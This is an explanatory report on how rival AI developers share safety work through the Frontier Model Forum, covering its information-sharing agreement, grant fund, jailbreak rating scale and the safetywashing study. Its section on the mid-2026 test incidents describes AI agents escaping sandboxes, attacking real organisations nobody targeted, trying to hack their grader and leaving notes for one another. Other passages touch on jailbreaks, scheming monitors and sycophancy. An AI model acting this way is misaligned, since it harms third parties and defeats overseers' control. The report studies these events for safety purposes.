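# Joint AI Safety Research Among Rival Frontier Companies

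## What is a joint safety body among rival AI companies?

A joint safety body is an organisation through which competing AI developers share, fund, carry out or set standards for safety work. Safety work aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. It covers testing models, building safeguards against misuse, securing systems against attack, and alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. The longest-running example among the leading developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded in 2023. Its members are frontier companies, meaning developers whose models are among the most capable.

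These companies also spend heavily on a capability race, a competition to build more powerful models sooner. Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry, wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic's competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure salaries, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while talking of a $30 trillion market. Yet in the same month, on 15 September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief Chris Lehane said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), Lehane saw ample precedent for this in the airlines, which compete for passengers but help one another avoid crashes.

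Companies help the rivals they are trying to beat partly because joint safety work requires fairly little of them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by pressing on whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if everyone held back. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, told the outlet's readers that survival depends on coordinating to slow down. A joint safety body need not attempt that, so a company can warn a rival about an attack on its safeguards while continuing to train its own next model. This makes such bodies much easier to set up than an agreement to slow down, but it is also why some people doubt that they achieve much.

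### Safety as pre-competitive research

Pre-competitive research is research that rivals do or fund together because they don't compete on its results. From the late 1980s, American chipmakers pooled work on manufacturing methods through a consortium called SEMATECH while still competing in chips. Safety research is a candidate for the same approach, mostly because of who benefits from it and who pays for it.

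Once a company publishes a better way to stop a model from helping with a bioweapon, its rivals can copy it. The spillover is the share of the benefit from one company's research that its rivals get without paying. Spillover was part of Dario Amodei's reason for founding Anthropic, where he is chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that other companies could adopt Anthropic's safety techniques once it published them. But a large spillover also weakens a company's reason to do the research. Suppose a safety method costs 10 to develop and is worth 4 to each of four companies. The total benefit is 16, and 12 of that goes to rivals, so the spillover is three quarters. No company would pay 10 alone for a benefit of 4. If all four split the cost equally, each pays 2.5 and has a net gain of 1.5.

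However, a company that refuses to pay still gets its 4, which is better than the 1.5 it would net by paying. Benefiting from others' work without contributing a fair share is called free riding. In this example, the project survives one free rider, because the other three each pay about 3.3 for something worth 4. With two free riders, the remaining two would have to pay 5 each, so they would do better to drop the project.

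A joint body can fight free riding by excluding companies that don't contribute. The founding announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, required members to develop frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety, and be willing to take part in joint initiatives. Exclusion keeps members contributing, but the company left outside may be the one that most needs the fix. The example also leaves out everybody who isn't an AI company. If the method would spare the public a great deal of harm, four companies that count only their own gains will still invest too little in it, whether or not they pool their funds.

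Rivals also suffer from each other's accidents. In mid-2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading them. People in the industry call the episode Hugging Face, after the AI company whose systems the agents breached. Axios reported that it shook OpenAI enough for the company to pause its own model training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that every frontier company should act as though the incident had happened to it, because milder ones had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. Rivals also have a commercial stake in each other's safety, because legislators alarmed by one company's accident are likely to write rules for all of them.

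Customers also give AI companies little financial incentive to protect against rare, large harms. A buyer can compare two models on price and speed, but can hardly see that one is slightly less likely to contribute to a catastrophe, and most of the damage would fall on other people anyway. AI companies earn more from improving everyday reliability, which business customers notice within a week.

Amodei's "race to the top" strategy tries to make AI companies compete on safety. He described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic, and wrote that after a few such messages the other companies nearly always took more interest in the practice. Amodei has an interest in presenting the strategy as effective, but his account is believable because good engineers are scarce. If it works as he described, safety helps a company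 recruit, and some safety work is competitive after all. A company then has a reason to publish its methods under its own name, and perhaps less reason to put its best people into a shared institute where it would also share the credit.

### What a joint body can do

Joint safety bodies have four possible functions, and each already has an example:

- Sharing information: all the Forum's members have signed an agreement to tell one another about flaws in models, threats against them and dangerous capabilities, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* set out.
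- Funding outside research: the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a pot of a little over $10 million, from the four founding companies and several philanthropists, for independent researchers.
- Carrying out research together: the Forum has drawn on what its members share to develop datasets for evaluating "dual-use" prompts, requests in biology or cybersecurity that could serve good or bad ends, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*.
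- Setting standards: the Forum has proposed a common scale for grading jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards, as Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported.

Research in the strict sense produces knowledge that nobody had before. Joint studies qualify, and so does funding outside researchers, though the companies then supply only the money. Sharing a warning passes existing knowledge from one company to another, so it isn't research, but it can be more useful than a research paper because the same flaw may be unfixed in other companies' models. A standard is an agreement about what to do with existing knowledge. The jailbreak scale may well require experiments, because it grades a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how broadly it works and how easily someone can deploy it. But the scale itself is a convention,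 like the scoring system that software companies use to rate security flaws.

The functions also fail in different ways. The problem of splitting costs applies to research, which is expensive to produce. Once a company has found a flaw, it can warn others at almost no expense, so it is more likely to be held back by embarrassment, legal risk or the wish to keep an advantage. A company can save money by ignoring a costly standard, so someone has to be able to enforce it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI modeled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, found no account yet of how it would enforce its standards.

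### Timeline, July 2023 to autumn 2026

- 26 July 2023: Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announce the Frontier Model Forum, ahead of what CNN (2023) called an expected push for binding law in the US and EU.
- 25 October 2023: the founders appoint Chris Meserole as the Forum's first executive director and announce the AI Safety Fund, in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023).
- 28 March 2025: the Frontier Model Forum announces the information-sharing agreement.
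- 11 December 2025: the Frontier Model Forum names new grantees of the AI Safety Fund.
- 6 April 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are sharing information through the Forum to catch Chinese competitors who copy their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).
- July 2026: the heads of the three companies back different referees, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summed up as a federal agency able to block releases (Amodei), an industry-funded body under federal oversight (Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind) and a US-led international forum (Sam Altman of OpenAI).
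- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls for slower progress and for common safety standards among companies in democracies.
- 15 September 2026: OpenAI confirms its safety work with Anthropic and Google, as Claims Journal reported.
- 24 September 2026: the three companies plan to launch a standards body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.
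- 29 September 2026: six AI companies sign a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, boiled down in part to "police yourselves".
- 10 November 2026: Ferreira reports the Forum's proposed jailbreak scale.

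### Two claims about these bodies

Supporters claim that pooling safety work lowers the risk from AI because a flaw that one company finds gets fixed at all of them, and research that no single company would pay for gets done. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), made a related argument in testimony for a June 2026 hearing. He said he had joined because more powerful models would require trusted channels for industry to inform the public and policymakers about capabilities and risks.

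If the supporters are right, companies should patch flaws that a rival found first, and do so sooner than they would have alone. Joint money should also pay for studies that no member was already going to run. Shared findings should occasionally lead a member to make a sacrifice, such as delaying a release or abandoning a feature. And members should not treat the added safety as a reason to go faster, because a large enough increase in speed can cancel the benefit.

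Critics claim that the bodies mainly give their members public credit for responsibility without a matching change in what they do. Karpf argued that industry captures its monitors when no government backs them. He was criticising Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators desks inside AI companies, and did not discuss the Forum. Amodei had cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, and Karpf replied that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them. He thought the closer parallel was Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. Aidan Gomez, who runs the competing Canadian AI company Cohere, went further and accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported.

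If a joint safety body mainly provides legitimacy cover, we would expect its announcements to cluster around moments when legislators are threatening to act, its standards to require roughly what members already do, and no member ever to be penalized. We would also expect its budget to stay small compared with what the companies spend on racing each other. Early signs on budgets favour the critics. The whole AI Safety Fund comes to about $10 million, and if Karpf's salary figures are right, a single engineer can cost as much. But budgets are a poor measure of information-sharing, which costs little even when it works.

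Much of the evidence fits both claims. The Forum's founders announced it just before an expected round of lawmaking, which companies might do either to seek cover or because they took the risks as seriously as the lawmakers did. The effort against model copying may keep dangerous capabilities from careless users, and it certainly protects the members' business. OpenAI's call for mandatory national safety requirements, made by Lehane (2026) in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, seems to be better evidence against the critics, since a company using voluntary bodies to avoid binding rules would have little reason to ask for them. But Karpf dismissed similar appeals from Amodei on the grounds that Anthropic supports the kind of regulation that favours Anthropic, and the same objection could apply to OpenAI.

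The claims can also both be partly true, since a body that passes on one useful warning a month may still earn its members far more credit than they deserve. A record of what each company learned from the others and then changed would be the best evidence for judging between the claims, but most of it is confidential. The Frontier Model Forum reported that in the first year of information-sharing, members exchanged vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks and used them to improve their safeguards, but it gave no count and no example of a flaw that a member fixed as a result.

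## What has the Frontier Model Forum done?

Since 2023 the Frontier Model Forum has set up a private channel for its members to warn one another, paid out about $9 million in research grants and published about two dozen papers on managing the risks of frontier models. It is a small organisation, with revenue of $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

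### Who belongs and who pays

Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in May 2024. The dated list in the Forum's *Publications* includes no announcement of any other member by the summer of 2026.

The Forum is legally a trade body, not a charity, because it is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business leagues. Member fees fund it, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. If fees supplied all of the 2025 revenue, each company paid an average of half a million dollars. The board consists entirely of member representatives, and four of the six directors in the annual report had titles in policy or public affairs, such as OpenAI's head of national security policy. People in such jobs can probably commit their company to a joint paper more easily than to a delayed release. The founders said in October 2023 that they would also appoint an advisory board with a range of perspectives,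 but the annual report lists none.

The Forum says it does not lobby, but it writes to US agencies that ask for views on AI policy and technical guidance. It had done so five times by March 2026.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* describes the entry conditions in more detail than the founding announcement. A company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, publish guidelines for handling those risks, and have a review process that can delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside evaluations and promise at least three years of funding. The conditions are mostly about having a process, and a company could meet them without ever having delayed a release. They apply only to entry and include no grounds for expelling a member.

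The Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company can trail the leaders by most of a year and still qualify. Even so, some obvious candidates are not members. Elon Musk's xAI is absent, although the US Commerce Department treated it as a peer of Google and Microsoft in May 2026 by signing agreements to test all three companies' most powerful models before release, as Fortune (2026) reported. None of the six members is Chinese. These absences matter more for the Forum's warnings, which go only to members, than for its papers, which anyone can read.

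### How the information-sharing agreement works

The founders were working on a way to disclose flaws to one another by October 2023, but they did not sign an agreement until March 2025. In the meantime, the Forum made a modest start with trial briefings on material that was already public. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the Forum made sure the right researchers at the other companies heard about it.

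The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means tampering with the material a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to get unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers may be, how they operate and what technical traces they leave.
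- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

Suppose a member finds a jailbreak that gets its model to help with a biological weapon. The agreement is voluntary, so the company decides whether to tell anyone. If it does, the information must fit one of the three categories, and it goes only to other members. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) limits recipients to a fixed list of uses. They may use the information to improve their safeguards, design tests, look for the same weakness in their own systems or plan for incidents. They may also generate training data from it, but only to close a known safety gap.

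The limits on use exist because safety information can be commercially valuable. Rivals can infer roughly how strong an unreleased model is from a report that it has become good at hacking. A company would hesitate to send such a report if the others could use it to plan their own products. The Forum has not described any way of checking that recipients keep to the list, so the arrangement seems to depend on trust and on whatever legal remedies the agreement contains.

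The members' experts and lawyers spent about a year defining the scope of the information sharing and setting up legal protections, partly because antitrust law restricts what competitors may tell one another. Keeping the categories narrow helps, since a collection of jailbreaks has little to do with prices or release dates.

Members exchanged vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and improved safety protocols in the first year, according to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update. The update's examples did not include a dangerous capability that a company had found in its own model, which is the kind of warning that would reveal the most to competitors. The Forum also said it intended to try sharing with frontier companies outside its membership, and in May it still described this as work in progress.

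In the summer of 2026, Amazon researchers allegedly found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. The US government responded with export controls, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* Both companies belong to the Forum, and its agreement clearly covers jailbreaks, but it isn't known whether the finding was shared through the Forum. A company that expects a reported jailbreak to lead to export controls has a strong reason not to report it. The Forum's May brief says more generally that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage.

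### Warnings about copying

Members have also used the Forum to counter companies that copy their models. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were trying to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor puts large numbers of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, according to Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies*. The Forum had published a brief on the subject on 23 February, a week after an update on information-sharing that did not mention copying.

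It is debatable whether this falls under the 2025 agreement. A competitor that breaks a company's terms of service to extract its model's abilities could count as a threat, because that category includes unauthorised access. The agreement's stated purpose, though, is to manage risks to national security and public safety. Copying is relevant to safety, but companies also have a large commercial interest in stopping it. US officials estimated that it costs American labs billions of dollars a year in profits. This interest may keep members using the channel, which could help them share safety warnings too. It also means that heavy use of the channel is not enough to show that members are doing safety work.

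### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund totals $12 million, according to the Forum's annual report, somewhat more than the founders and philanthropists first pledged. Neither Amazon nor Meta is listed among its supporters. The fund has made two rounds of grants. The first, which opened in April 2024, gave $4 million to 12 recipients for tests of biological risk and for ways to deal with dangerous capabilities and spot deceptive behaviour in models. The second gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025. That leaves less than $3 million, before deducting the cost of running the fund.

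The second round covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents, and drew over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, received a grant to build monitors that detect an agent's scheming from its outward behaviour alone. Morgan State University is comparing how people handle cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. About a year passed between the call for proposals and the grants, which is slow for research on models that developers replace every few months.

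The fund's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. It has 322 questions, with original photographs and microscope images, on practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. A model that scores well could help someone fix a failing experiment, and that ability is a better measure of danger than textbook knowledge. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use the test. It is close to an ideal case of pre-competitive research, because every developer needs such a test and no developer uses it to sell models. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, but their release awaits a review of whether publishing them would reveal dangerous information.

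The Frontier Model Forum took over management of the AI Safety Fund after the Meridian Institute, which had been running it, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* had described Meridian as an independent administrator. The fund exists partly to pay for independent evaluations of frontier models, but it is now managed by an organisation run by the developers of those models. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects aimed at what it calls urgent bottlenecks.

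### What the reports standardise

By the summer of 2026 the Forum had published 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports. All five reports and a few of the briefs concern frontier AI frameworks. In these documents, a developer names severe risks, sets the level of capability at which each becomes serious, and commits to testing its models and adding safeguards if they reach that level. The technical reports cover each of these steps, as well as the use of outside assessors. The fifth report, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), applies this procedure to hacking and notes that every member has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

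These papers mainly standardise vocabulary and the order of the steps, and each company still decides how much risk it will accept. A brief from May 2025 goes somewhat further, describing an emerging consensus on one core threshold for biological risk, the point at which a model needs closer assessment or stronger safeguards. Another brief sorts the results of biological safety tests into those that companies should publish, those that only trusted experts should see, and those that should stay private. A common vocabulary helps regulators and outside assessors, who otherwise have to compare six differently worded documents, but a company could adopt all of it without making any of its models safer.

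The November 2026 scale for rating jailbreaks is more practical. It covers only jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities, and rates them on the three factors described earlier plus how easily someone could discover the jailbreak. The scale grew out of work across the industry. In July, Anthropic had published an early draft of a similar scale, made with partners in its Glasswing programme, which gives selected organisations access to a powerful model so that they can secure their software. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* carries endorsements from every member except Meta, and the Forum is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum has not yet shown that different assessors would give the same jailbreak the same rating, but says it will test this.

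A common measure is needed. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI, which also holds a grant from the AI Safety Fund, ran identical attacks against four frontier models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest models and none for the two strongest. If the weak models came from Forum members, very large gaps remained between members after more than a year of sharing jailbreaks. If they came from outsiders, the result supports letting more companies in.

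### The 2026 test incidents

In mid-2026, models from at least three of the six members attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The developers had told the models to break into an artificial target, and had usually turned off the normal safeguards to measure their full ability. The models went on to break into systems outside the test.

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic had different causes. OpenAI's agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages, and then attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's models already had internet access because the outside firm Irregular, which was running the test environments, had left those environments connected. The instructions told the models that they had no connection. The New York Times' *How do you safely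 test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* described Irregular as the common factor in the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. That seems to be wrong for the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI says took place in an internal evaluation. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* explained that Irregular was involved in a later OpenAI case.

The order of events matters for judging the agreement. The main sources for that order are Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026).

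- April: the earliest of Anthropic's incidents takes place, and nobody notices.
- 12 May: an OpenAI agent in training leaves a note for other agents in Artifactory, which gradually becomes their message board. On the same day the Forum publishes its brief on information sharing and incident reporting.
- Late May: an OpenAI agent reaches the internet. An internal team sees some of this activity, but its significance does not reach the people who handle the trouble in July.
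- 4 to 8 July: the agents' traffic knocks out Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes its tests, and the agents find new ways out.
- 10 to 13 July: the agents break into Hugging Face, which discloses the attack on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible.
- 19 to 21 July: a security alert leads OpenAI to the agents. It connects them to the attack, notifies Hugging Face and tells the public.
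- 23 and 24 July: Anthropic starts to search 141,006 of its own test runs, halts its hacking tests on the first day and has found all three incidents by the second.
- 27 to 30 July: Anthropic informs Irregular and contacts the affected organisations, then publishes its findings and urges other labs to run the same search.
- First week of August: OpenAI discloses its case involving Irregular, and Meta discloses that its model Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an outside organisation.

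### Did the agreement cover them?

The agreement covered these incidents only in part. The models' actions fit under capabilities of concern, which include hacking and autonomy. The flaws that allowed those actions fit less well under vulnerabilities, because that category covers flaws in models, and these were in a contractor's network settings and another company's software. The threats category covers attacks on models, but here the models were the attackers. A company that wanted to warn its rivals could still have argued that the agreement covered the warning, and the permitted uses include improving tests and preparing for incidents. But the agreement did not require any company to send a warning.

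The Forum's May brief distinguishes information sharing, which is what the channel is for, from incident reporting and incident response. Information sharing is a continuing, voluntary exchange meant to prevent future harm. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government body after an event that meets set criteria, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is containing the damage. In slides for a workshop two days later at NIST, the US standards agency, the Forum stated that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting", so it would be unfair to blame it for not reporting the Hugging Face attack to the authorities.

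However, the brief does leave near misses and early warning signs to voluntary sharing, because other companies may learn from them even when they are too minor for a formal report. OpenAI's observation in late May was a good example. An agent had reached the internet from an environment where it wasn't permitted access, but had not yet harmed any outside company, as far as the published timeline shows. By the Forum's own reasoning, that was the time to warn other companies.

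### Could a warning have helped?

Anthropic's reaction is the best evidence that sharing the information earlier could have helped. Two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, Anthropic began to search its records, and within two days it found incidents that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. OpenAI's internal team had seen unauthorised internet access about eight weeks earlier. If OpenAI had told the other Forum members then, Anthropic might have run its search at the end of May. That would have been too late to prevent the April incident, but it could have prevented any later ones.

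The incidents at Irregular are stronger evidence for this, because several members were exposed to the same fault. In one of Anthropic's cases, the model was supposed to attack an invented company, but that company shared its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real company. Meta's model did the same thing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (The Star, 2026) reports that Meta called its incident similar to those at other companies. The message "check whether Irregular's test machines are online" would have been easy to send and act on, and would have revealed no commercial secret.

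Nobody was in a position to send a warning. Anthropic and Irregular did not know about the open connection until late July. At OpenAI, the people who had seen the warning signs were not responsible for security incidents, and a company that fails to pass a warning between its own teams is unlikely to pass it to a competitor. Transformer noted that detection took at least several days in every case, and sometimes weeks or months. Better monitoring would therefore have helped more in the spring of 2026 than a better agreement, because an agreement could only have helped after somebody had noticed a problem and understood that it might affect others.

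Once OpenAI did understand, its public announcement was enough to prompt Anthropic's search. Anthropic's own announcement then reached every developer, including those outside the Forum. Neither Anthropic's post nor OpenAI's August summary mentions the Forum, but members may still have used the private channel. Fortune (2026) reported that three days after OpenAI's first disclosure, outside researchers were still asking the company how the models had got out and what they had accessed. Other Forum members may already have had some of those answers.

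### What outsiders cannot check

The sharing is confidential by design, with good reason, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But this means outsiders have to rely on the Forum's own summary. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reviewed the agreement in November 2025 and concluded that the details of its implementation and use were unclear. The progress update three months later clarified little, and the May brief credited sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" without describing any.

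Outsiders cannot tell whether all six members send warnings or whether some free ride by only receiving them. They also cannot find out how long a member takes to fix a flaw that another has reported, or whether a warning has ever delayed a release. The Forum could publish the number of warnings per year, the number of members that sent at least one, and the typical time to a fix without helping attackers, because these figures would reveal nothing about any particular jailbreak.

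## What safety research can rivals share?

AI companies give up little competitive advantage when they share tests and lessons from accidents, but much more when they share training methods. For a lot of other safety research, the loss is hard to judge, because work that makes a model safer often makes it more useful to customers too. Sharing such work may help a rival sell a better product.

### How an alignment method became a product

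The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers developed it to train AI systems towards goals that nobody can write down precisely, such as giving a helpful and honest answer. People pick the better answer from each pair a model produces. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

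A language model without RLHF continues the text it receives, so it may respond to a question with a list of similar questions. After RLHF, it usually answers. This brings the model closer to what its users intend, which is both the aim of alignment and what people pay for.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. His *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) defended that work against the charge that it had done more harm than good. He argued that RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, because imitation learning, in which a model copies good answers written by people, worked nearly as well. A commenter on the post found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success, since RLHF was roughly the only thing that set ChatGPT apart from the earlier GPT-3. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment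 would have, by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation.

The commenter overstated the role of RLHF, because ChatGPT also ran on a newer model than GPT-3 and had a free chat interface. According to another comment in the same discussion, the team behind ChatGPT would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good without the earlier alignment work. If that is right, the alignment researchers didn't make the product possible but brought it forward by months. Even so, a lead of a few months is much of a frontier company's commercial advantage, so a company would still have good reason to hesitate before sharing a method like RLHF.

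### The safetywashing study

If safety and capability overlap this much, a joint safety body could fund capability research without realising it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured the overlap in the tests that researchers use to track safety. The title refers to presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

They started with the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put every test on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results along which the models differed most. If B is the table of results, with one row per model, and PC₁ is the list of weights, then the capability score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ. This score captured about 71% of the variation among the models.

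Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The researchers scored every test so that a higher result meant a safer model.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
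|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising very capable models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
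| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Seeks little power in text-based games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge that is useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four safety tests in the table are hard to tell apart from capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety tests they examined were closely correlated with capability. In ethics, they found a rough pattern in which scores on tests of what a model knows about right and wrong rose with capability, while scores on tests of how it behaves did not. More capable models were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

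A joint body that judged its work by TruthfulQA could report progress every time its members trained a larger model. Ren and colleagues recommended that the creators of each new safety test report how closely its scores correlate with capability. A joint fund could easily make this a condition of its grants.

The study shows that more capable models score better on tests of truthfulness and ethics, but not that research on those topics helps anyone build a more capable model. A test whose scores correlate strongly with capability can also be useful for comparing two safety methods on the same model, because capability is then held roughly constant. Ren and colleagues accepted this but doubted that developers would limit themselves to such comparisons. They cited Google DeepMind, which had reported results on part of a bias test called BBQ as a measure of safety, although the test's designers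 had included that part only for comparison.

Later results suggest that the correlations can change. In 2024, more capable models were slightly easier to jailbreak. OpenAI (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, generally resisted jailbreaks much better than models that answer at once. In that case, a technique that raised capability also raised safety. But OpenAI found no consistent relation between reasoning and a model's tendency to scheme against its users. The wide gap between the strongest and weakest models in FAR.AI's jailbreak tests also suggests that a developer's own safety work still matters a great deal. None of these tests repeated the 2024 calculation, but they support the 2024 paper's advice to recheck the correlations as training methods change.

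### Which kinds of work help a rival most?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines a harder problem than cooperation between companies: cooperation between countries such as the US and China. It identifies four dangers of joint work, which could raise AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance for sabotage, such as planting a hidden weakness in shared software.

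They applied these to four areas of research and judged two fairly suitable for cooperation. These were verification, meaning ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it, and protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, which consist mostly of common knowledge. They thought shared infrastructure and the evaluation of models were riskier, though still worth considering. They also cited an encouraging precedent from the early 1960s, when the US gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The US benefited from safer Soviet weapons, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked.

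Companies in the same country have less reason to fear sabotage or the loss of national secrets, and more reason to fear losing customers. For them, the most important of the four dangers is probably that a rival catches up. Ordered roughly from the smallest gain for a rival to the largest, the main kinds of safety work are:

- Incident lessons: A warning about the open internet connection at Irregular would not have improved anyone's product. The main exception is an incident that reveals how capable an unreleased model is.
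- Test methods: A company that sees a rival's test learns what to look for in its own models. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* describes a free dataset of attacks on models that other developers and researchers have downloaded hundreds of thousands of times. Some tests are more sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues pointed out that the instruction to "think step by step", which evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability, also went into commercial products. And a test of weapons knowledge would help a developer who wanted a model to have that knowledge.
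- Safeguards: These include filters that block dangerous requests and monitors that watch what an AI agent does. A rival that copies one saves the cost of developing it. Detailed descriptions can also help attackers, so a company may want to restrict who sees them even if it doesn't mind helping the rival.
- Interpretability tools: These let researchers examine what happens inside a model. They could help a developer find out why a model makes mistakes and then improve it. For now the gain is uncertain, because, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, noted, nobody can yet use them to oversee AI agents reliably.
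- Training methods: These can improve a rival's product directly, as RLHF did. The amount of detail matters. A paper that explains an idea gives away much less than the data, code and settings that make it work.
- Model weights: These are the numbers that training produces, and they amount to the product itself. Anyone who has them can run the model without paying for it and train away its safeguards. Companies can, however, develop common standards for protecting weights without showing them to one another.

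Companies have been quite willing to share evaluations, although Bucknall and colleagues placed these among the riskier areas for rival countries to cooperate on. The risk comes mostly from tests of weapons-related abilities and from techniques for drawing out a model's full capabilities, neither of which is involved in testing whether a chatbot flatters its users.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

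In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. All six were already available to the public.

Each company tested the other's models through an API, the interface through which software developers normally pay to use a model, so neither needed the other's weights. Each also switched off some of the external safeguards that would have blocked the other's tests, which made it easier to see what the models themselves would do.

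OpenAI's tests fell into four groups:

- Conflicting instructions: The tests checked whether a user could talk a model out of rules set by the company deploying it. Both Claude models did slightly better than o3 at following the original rules. In the easier of two tests of keeping a secret, both Claude models and o3 had perfect scores.
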